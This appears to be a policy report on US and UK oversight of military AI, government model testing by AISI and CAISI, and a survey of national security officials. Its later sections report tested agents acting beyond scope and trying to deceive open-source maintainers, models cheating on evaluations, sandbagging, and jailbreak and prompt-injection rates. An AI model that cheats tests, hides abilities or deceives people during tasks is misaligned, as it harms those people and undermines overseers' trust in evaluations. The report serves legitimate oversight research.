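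The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of its other members are the second-ranking officers of the services and senior civilians. The committee is therefore very well placed to influence decisions, but it probably lacks much time or technical skill. The law requires it to meet only four times a year. Its report is due in January 2027, with a public version, and the committee's mandate ends that December.

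The second body is a team that must write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress asked for performance standards, test procedures and levels of scrutiny that rise with the risk of each use. The team can accept assessments by other agencies, so the Pentagon could use CAISI's work. The framework will apply to "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year among other conditions, so a targeting aid with 200 specialist users would not qualify even if many lives depended on it.

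| Task | Who ordered it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the steering committee | Congress | 1 April 2026 |
| Set up the model-assessment team | Congress | 1 June 2026 |
| Update the autonomous weapons directive | President | 3 September 2026 |
| Submit standard test methods | President | 3 October 2026 |
| Report from the steering committee | Congress | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the assessment framework | Congress | 1 June 2027 |
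| Assess all major AI systems | Congress | 1 January 2028 |

In the January strategy, Hegseth wanted new models in use 30 days after release, but the framework for judging them is due almost 17 months after he signed it. The Pentagon could replace a model many times before anyone had to assess the system it runs in.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would go further. It would make the DNI review every use of AI that informs lethal targeting and require analysts to label AI outputs used in such work. It would also fund research into how the intelligence agencies' own AI could start an accidental escalation with a foreign country, for instance when there is no time to check a result independently. Senators evidently thought that nobody was doing enough of this already. Yet the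 bill would also abolish the agencies' chief data officer and their innovation unit.

### How a military tests a weapon or a decision aid

Militaries call the whole process testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces the data, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that a system built to that specification does what its users need in the conditions they will face.

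A fatal accident shows why verification is not enough. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered types used all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The software apparently followed its rules, but the rules were wrong for Iraq.

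For a newer example, take an AI system that looks for missile launchers in drone video and flags them to an analyst. A thorough process would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer writes down the task, the conditions (terrain, weather, type of camera) and the acceptable rates of missed launchers and false alarms.
2. Testers look for gaps in the training data, such as a lack of pictures with snow.
3. They run the model on labelled video that it did not see in training, and count the errors separately for each condition.
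4. Engineers connect the model to the real cameras, networks and screens and test the whole system.
5. Ordinary analysts use it in a realistic exercise while an opposing team tries to fool it with camouflage and decoys. Testers record what the analysts decide as well as what the model flags, because a tired analyst may accept every flag.
6. A senior official decides whether to field the system, and with what limits.
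7. Units report errors in use, and testers repeat the relevant steps whenever the model or the mission changes.

If the system can also fire, testers must show that operators can stop it and that it behaves safely when it loses contact with them.

All this is harder for a system that learns from data than for ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit rules that a tester can read and check. A learned system has no written rule for what a launcher looks like. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, which engineers can interpret only in part.

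Testers of ordinary software can also sort inputs into groups that the program treats alike, then try a few from each group. With a learned system, two pictures that look the same to a person may get different answers, so success on one is weaker evidence of success on the other. Testers so have to rely more on statistics, which takes many trials.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in less than 1 per cent of uses, testers need 299 independent trials in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 299. To show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, they need 2,995.

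These figures hold only for conditions like those of the test, which an enemy will work hard to change, and only for the version of the model tested. Repairs to ordinary software usually change a known part of it, so testers can concentrate on that part, but retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere. A unit that received a new model every 30 days would need about 100 flawless trials a day to show the lower failure rate again each time. Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but someone then has to validate it.

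General-purpose chatbots are harder still. Soldiers will use them for tasks that nobody wrote down, so testers cannot properly complete even the first step.

The Pentagon's main rules for testing autonomous weapons are in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive aims to make failures less likely and less harmful, and requires realistic tests before fielding and further tests after changes to a system. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific test protocols for AI, which is one reason Trump's order to update it matters.

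It is also unclear which systems the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if a separate missile does the damage. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says tighter definitions would be enough, and warns that people routinely confuse the existing categories. How officials classify a program affects who tests it, and one classed as an office tool may never undergo the trials that a weapon must pass.

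### Cuts and empty posts

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it worked. The armed services run most of the trials, but the office approves their test plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

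In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The test ranges stayed open, but fewer independent staff remained to question the services' conclusions from the tests.

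The later documents did little to restore that independence. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor the public text of Trump's memorandum mentions the test office. Congress did not put the office's director on the steering committee or the model-assessment team, though the defence secretary could do so. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals for fiscal 2027 would create regional test hubs and a central repository of facilities that the forces could use. These could speed up trials but would not replace the analysts who left.

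Another Pentagon office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, struggled to fill its posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October. That is 126 for each member of the office's staff, although other parts of the Pentagon do the detailed work.

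The auditors also found that the officials who were meant to settle problems together had not defined their roles or how often to meet. GAO had made a similar complaint in December 2023, when it reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce because it had never formally defined that workforce. By October 2026 GAO was suggesting that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

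The responsible-AI staff belong to the office of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Pentagon leaders also moved that office from the senior leadership into the research and engineering branch, a change that CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called a demotion. Hegseth gave the office the job of speeding up AI, and Congress put its head in charge of the model-assessment team, so the same official must push models into use within 30 days and write the rules for judging them.

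The NSA's AI Security Center has been given more work. The agency announced the centre in 2023, and Congress later wrote it into law. At first it mainly worked on protecting AI systems from attackers. Lawfare reports that Congress used the fiscal 2026 act to ask it for guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Trump then told it to help the Pentagon and intelligence agencies form security partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming.

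The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would add a facility where outside researchers could test models before release, if the developers agreed. Under the bill, the centre would use resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The drafters may have copied an older text, but the error casts doubt on whether the facility would have the computers it needs. The NSA does not publish the centre's staff numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has grown along with its duties.

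### The case for speed, and the reply

Hegseth's argument deserves to be taken seriously. If China fields better AI first, American soldiers may die because their own forces waited for another round of tests. Nobody holds an inquiry into deaths caused by delay. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department historically used too little AI. The war in Ukraine also lends the argument some support, as the U.S. Intelligence Community observed that both sides there develop new measures and countermeasures within weeks. A weapon that spends two years in testing may therefore be obsolete when it arrives.

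The usual reply is that untested systems fail in use, when failure does the most harm. A system that kills friendly troops may also spread more slowly, because soldiers stop trusting it. GAO's auditors made a similar point, writing that responsible development would let soldiers adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

Another difficulty with Hegseth's sentence about alignment is that which of the two risks is greater depends on how the AI is used. He is almost certainly right about a program that drafts routine letters, since its mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. For a program that selects targets, the answer depends on how often it errs and whether people catch the errors. The Pentagon would find that out by testing, and if it treats testing as a blocker, it will have trouble noticing when the sentence stops being true.

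A sensible compromise would be to test systems in proportion to the harm they could do, and to field low-risk ones immediately. Congress asked for roughly this when it told the model-assessment team to match scrutiny to the risk of each use. The Pentagon would still need enough skilled testers for the dangerous cases, and it has been short of them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a model. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and the two sides went to court.

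The Pentagon had a real concern, because a supplier that can decide which missions its product serves has some power over military policy. But Horowitz reasonably asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. Officials who end a contract with a developer may also lose informal access to its researchers.

Trump's memorandum turned the threat into a general rule that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But it allows waivers of up to a year, including for testing arrangements and sharing threat intelligence. The White House apparently saw that the government might still need to examine the models of a company it had stopped buying from.

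The government kept some access to Anthropic's models after the break, since CAISI seems to have tested one in June. The effect on other companies is less clear. Some may cooperate more to avoid the same treatment, while others may become more careful about what they tell officials.

### Britain and China

British ministers have used more cautious language than Hegseth, but Britain has similar problems with capacity. A Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI, issued in November 2024, makes senior officers accountable for responsible use in their parts of the organisation. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported that the ministry's practice on AI did not match its rhetoric, and that it needed better skills, data and digital infrastructure. The committee was mainly worried that Britain was adopting AI too slowly. A House of Lords committee, by contrast, had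 urged the government in December 2023 to proceed cautiously with AI in weapons.

The ministry has its own scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It also relies on QinetiQ, a private company that sells defence technology and has run many of Britain's military test ranges since 2003. Britain has no close equivalent of the American test office, whose director reports to Congress on whether weapons work. So although Britain's civilian testing institute is much stronger than CAISI, its arrangements for military AI are not obviously stronger than America's.

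Much less information is public about China. Its military leaders want what they call "intelligentised" warfare. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has no public counterpart to GAO's audits, so outsiders cannot compare its promises with its staffing.

For a study published in 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts in Chinese military journals. Many of the experts doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat and described weaknesses in their own military's data and testing. If they were right, China may be less able to field reliable AI quickly than Americans who argue for speed assume. But they wrote before the current generation of models, and specialists who want larger research budgets have a reason to describe problems.

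## What government tests of AI models have found

Britain's AISI has published more than any other testing institute about what frontier models can do, and most of its results concern hacking. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time taken over a small simulated company network from start to finish. By November two models could take over AISI's hardest network in every completed run. America's CAISI has published less, mostly about Chinese models, so outsiders know much more about the quality of British testing than American.

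### How an institute tests a model

Developers give government institutes access to a version of the model, often before release and sometimes with safeguards reduced. Testers may have the model only briefly, so they need to prepare their tasks before it arrives. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released it about a week later.

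The simplest cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" challenges. Testers hide a piece of text called the flag in a system with security flaws, and a model shows it can break in by returning the flag. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest typically need ten years' experience.

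Each capture-the-flag challenge tests a narrow skill, but an attack on a real company may take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through from beginning to end. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and gave little evidence of how a model would cope with defenders' monitoring.

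Testers run each task several times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also limit how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) the model may use in a run. A low limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI allowed 100 million tokens a run on its ranges in April, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI later found that raising the limits also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

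The scores need a baseline, such as the performance of a human expert. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. The task was reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

AISI combines many such comparisons into a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80 per cent reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. Models released that spring exceeded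 even the faster trend.

The testers report their findings to their own government and to the developer, who can fix safeguards before release. The public may get a shorter account later.

### The cyber ranges

AISI's first widely reported range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in three of 10 attempts in April and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

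A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but a newer version succeeded in May, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Reported | Model | Range | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
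| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in three of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The December results are less likely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of solving the range 12 times in a row.

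Zero Energy is much harder than the earlier ranges. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak path for a model to find. The models received a single objective, administrative control of the research section, and had to work out the rest themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes that the range's designers had not intended.

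GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber danger. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If the results surprise the people who build the tests, they will probably also surprise ministers who plan around last year's tests.

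### How far the December result goes

AISI described the limits of the test at length, and they matter. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- The models' safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.
- Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defender was watching or responding.
- One important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates.
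- The network was small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most companies rely heavily on cloud services.
- A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended.

The last of these is the most awkward, because AISI was testing whether a model could get through a hardened network and the error made that easier. The older GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so the test was far from trivial, and the gap between the models is solid evidence of progress. How well the two Astra models would do without the error is less certain.

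The lack of defenders may matter even more. Irregular, the firm that helped build AISI's advanced challenges, also ran its own evaluation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements in finding and exploiting flaws, but almost none in evasion, where the model averaged 52 per cent against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That last result seems to contradict AISI's, but the two may have used "hardened" differently, and an attacker who is bad at hiding does much better when nobody is looking. A test with alert defenders would help to explain the difference.

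Other limits could make the tests understate the danger. AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though many criminals would use them that way.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, so they did not have what AISI tested. Their attacks therefore provide little evidence about whether the December result exaggerates the danger, but they show that even much weaker models are useful to criminals.

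### Results outside hacking

AISI also tests models on chemistry, biology and the ability to work unsupervised. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and advising on experiments that had gone wrong. The models could complete software tasks about an hour long more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with under 5 per cent in late 2023.

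The biology results are harder to interpret than the cyber ones. A model that takes over a simulated network has done something very like a real attack, but after a model writes a good protocol, someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, where novices may fail in ways that written advice can't prevent. CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift addresses this problem, but testing people in laboratories is slow and expensive, and the models may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

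AISI tests models' safeguards as well as their abilities. It found that it could still bypass the safeguards of every system it examined in some way, although protection was improving. Its testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. According to the British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one for the best-protected models had risen from minutes to several hours, which would deter casual users but perhaps not patient ones.

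### Open models trail closed ones by months

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off users, but users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it in private. Governments therefore want to know how long dangerous abilities take to spread from closed models to open ones, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 of their narrow tasks and also ran it on the cyber ranges. They measured the gap by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases.

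The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the ranges. AISI treated the range comparison as weaker evidence because it had few ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the narrow tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones".

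The open models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts, which a comparison of average scores does not capture. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

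If the gap stayed the same, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and the later jump to Zero Energy may be even harder to copy.

### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published its first large comparison, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). DeepSeek's models were weaker overall, especially at software and cyber tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with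 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a reasonable concern for a government but a different kind of danger from these security weaknesses.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the findings as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that CAISI had found no hidden code or data theft in the models themselves, and that weak resistance to jailbreaks is common among open models. His first point is fair, but a company choosing a model for its agents still needs to know how easily outsiders could hijack them. His objection weakens Lutnick's conclusion more than it weakens CAISI's measurements.

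In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

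In the second test, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network once in 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in April, so Kimi K3 was roughly level with a model five months older, which agrees with AISI's estimate of the gap. An open model had solved the range just over three months after Mythos Preview first did, so the gap was shorter by that measure.

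CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty would solve about 91 per cent of them if it gained 400 points. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mistakenly describes this as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for a model that already solves half the tasks. On this scale, Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but have always stayed behind American ones.

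The main problem with the comparison is that CAISI and AISI tested the American models with safeguards disabled, as CAISI stated. This is the right way to compare the most each model can do, but it doesn't show what an attacker can get. The public cannot buy those versions of the American models, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Chinese model may well be more useful to a criminal without special access, but someone who reads only that it performs "significantly below" American models could easily conclude the opposite.

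The institutes also called the Kimi K3 assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's place on the scale came from ExploitBench alone, which tests one kind of skill. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on that benchmark within months. The benchmark can therefore no longer measure how far ahead the best models are.

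Outside testers broadly agree with CAISI that safeguards are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given. AISI's testers also met few refusals from open models. There is little sign that CAISI got these results wrong, though it may have political reasons to publish mainly about Chinese models.

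### Does AISI find more than CAISI?

Transformer found credits for AISI but none for CAISI in the documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable (another Anthropic model), but developers' earlier publications credited both institutes. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said AISI had sent more than a dozen reports about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. That month, Anthropic credited both institutes with finding flaws. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, records that both had early access.

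So CAISI's testers can find flaws, and developers have been willing to say so. CAISI's smaller staff is one possible reason developers did not report more such findings later, but there are others. AISI has a dedicated red team for safeguards, and CAISI may do different work. Developers also often gave CAISI models without safeguards. Testers may learn a great deal about how well such a model hacks without being credited with finding a vulnerability, because there are no safeguards to test.

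Secrecy is another likely reason. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that CAISI and the NSA had access to Mythos Preview in April, but CISA did not. If some of that testing was classified, a developer could not describe the results in a public document. Developers also write these documents and decide whom to thank in them.

The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-6 Astra. Gooding reports that independent tests found the model exceeding its permitted scope, and AISI published a similar finding in September, so AISI was probably one of the testers. AISI probably does find more flaws in safeguards than CAISI. The credits are much weaker evidence that AISI understands the models' dangers better, because CAISI's most important findings are the least likely to appear in them.

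### AISI's own incident

In late July 2026, some AI agents that AISI was testing took harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

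The overall rate was about 8 per cent of runs, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of 43 that used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 that used it, and the remaining five models accounted for none. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused material that earlier ones had left behind, so these figures do not give a reliable rate for each model.

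AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and errors in its instructions made some tasks look impossible to complete legitimately. It admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the behaviour went unnoticed until general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour.

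This was a serious lapse by an organisation whose job includes anticipating such behaviour, but AI developers with much larger budgets had made similar mistakes. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer.

AISI's response is better evidence of its quality. It told the people affected, published the numbers and its own errors, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By the end of September it had tested for the same kind of behaviour in simulations and found it more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. In October it described changes to its security and published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Few government bodies examine their own failures so quickly in public. AISI also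 named the developers whose models were involved, although it depends on their goodwill for access to their models.

The incident produced some of the best evidence any government has on loss of control. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI had not seen such behaviour so clearly in the real world before. AISI said it did not know how likely this was elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that the people were real.

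### Hidden abilities, borrowed access and the use of results

A model may do better or worse in a test than it would in use. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations in July 2026, meaning that models sometimes reached the required answer without doing what the test was meant to measure. Testers who look only at scores will then overestimate the models' ability. To detect cheating, they have to read the record of what the model did, which can be 100 million tokens long for a single run on a cyber range.

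A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI ran a game to test whether testers could detect it. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried 10 methods of identifying them. The second team could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from those that were simply weaker. Further training on a correct example recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This training also requires a level of access to the model that developers do not always give.

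In April 2026 AISI ran an agent in a closed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. There is no public evidence that any model has used such knowledge to hide a dangerous ability from AISI, but testers would struggle to notice if one had.

Limited access to models restricts what even the best tests can establish. Every model in the published Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, though AISI said it expected to test other developers' models later. Until it does, nobody can use the range to tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or typical of frontier models. The developer also chooses which version of a model to provide and when.

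A good test also does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, but had no power to delay the release, and OpenAI had already given the model its highest cyber rating. The British government responded publicly about two weeks after the launch, when AISI published its results and NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their risks had changed. Ministers may have known earlier, but the government has not published what they were told or what they considered doing about it.

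## Surveys of officials

In a survey of 111 people published in September 2026, American national security practitioners widely said that their community underestimates how fast AI is improving and lacks the experts to check what companies tell it. But this was their opinion of their colleagues, and nobody tested what either group knew. Other surveys have asked officials how often they use AI or whether they feel informed about it. No published survey appears to have measured what senior officials know about AI.

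### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It found people through professional networks and suggestions from other respondents, so the sample was a convenience sample. IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey. The survey had more than 70 questions and was meant to take 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 for taking part. Sixteen people answered in an interview.

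*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of its respondents worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The respondents were unusually involved with AI. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs.

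In response to an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, respondents most often mentioned the speed of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that colleagues assume they have more time than they do, and that planning has not caught up with AI agents.

Many also complained that the government lacks in-house expertise. They wrote that senior officials know too little about the technology to separate hype from reality, so the government depends on companies whose claims it cannot check. Several worried that companies could use this dependence to shape policy in their favour. Others blamed years of underinvestment in testing. Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, almost none thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

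Some respondents thought officials underrate AI, while others thought officials believe too much of what vendors say. Both could be right, since an official might expect too much of a chatbot at headquarters and still underestimate what a hacker could do with the same model. One respondent said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, but underestimate how hard it is to integrate into military equipment.

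A minority disagreed with the general alarm. One person thought that "leadership has focused too much on the risk" and that this was holding back innovation. Several rejected artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a basis for policy and suspected companies of defining the term to attract investment. On the trade-off between speed and safety in developing AI, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent leaned towards speed, so the sample included people who do not want to slow AI down.

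### Speed of response and loss of control

When asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent of respondents chose speed of response, 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 per cent chose coordination between government and companies. These answers are better evidence about how findings lead to decisions than about how well agencies understand the dangers, because an agency can understand a danger and still take a year to buy a defence against it. Respondents also criticised decision-making elsewhere in the survey, writing that no process exists for acting on a warning sign of loss of control.

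Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, but about a quarter of respondents put it at 15 per cent or lower, and about a quarter at 75 per cent or higher.

Some of this disagreement may come from different interpretations of "AI operating outside human control". One person might count AISI's July incident, when agents under test acted against real people, while another might apply the phrase only to something permanent and worldwide. Even so, the spread of answers suggests that long experience in national security does not settle the question. AI researchers also disagree widely about such risks, so the spread does not indicate that officials are especially ignorant. Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent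 sceptical.

### Officials judging other officials

The IST survey directly supports only the claim that officials say officials do not understand AI, not that this is true. It asked people how familiar they were with AI concepts, how often they used AI tools and what they thought of the wider community, but did not check any of this with factual questions.

The open question was also leading. It asked for the most significant gap, so someone who thought colleagues understood AI well had no natural way to say so except to skip the question, which was optional. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe near-universal agreement that the sector underestimates the pace of progress, but do not say how many people wrote this. They used language models to help find themes in the answers, then read the full text themselves.

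People who care about AI were also more likely to take part, as the authors acknowledge. About 65 people chose speed of response as a main gap. Another 239 were invited but did not complete the survey. If none of them agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 19 per cent; if all of them did, it would be 87 per cent. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it down. The people IST invited were also not a random sample of officials.

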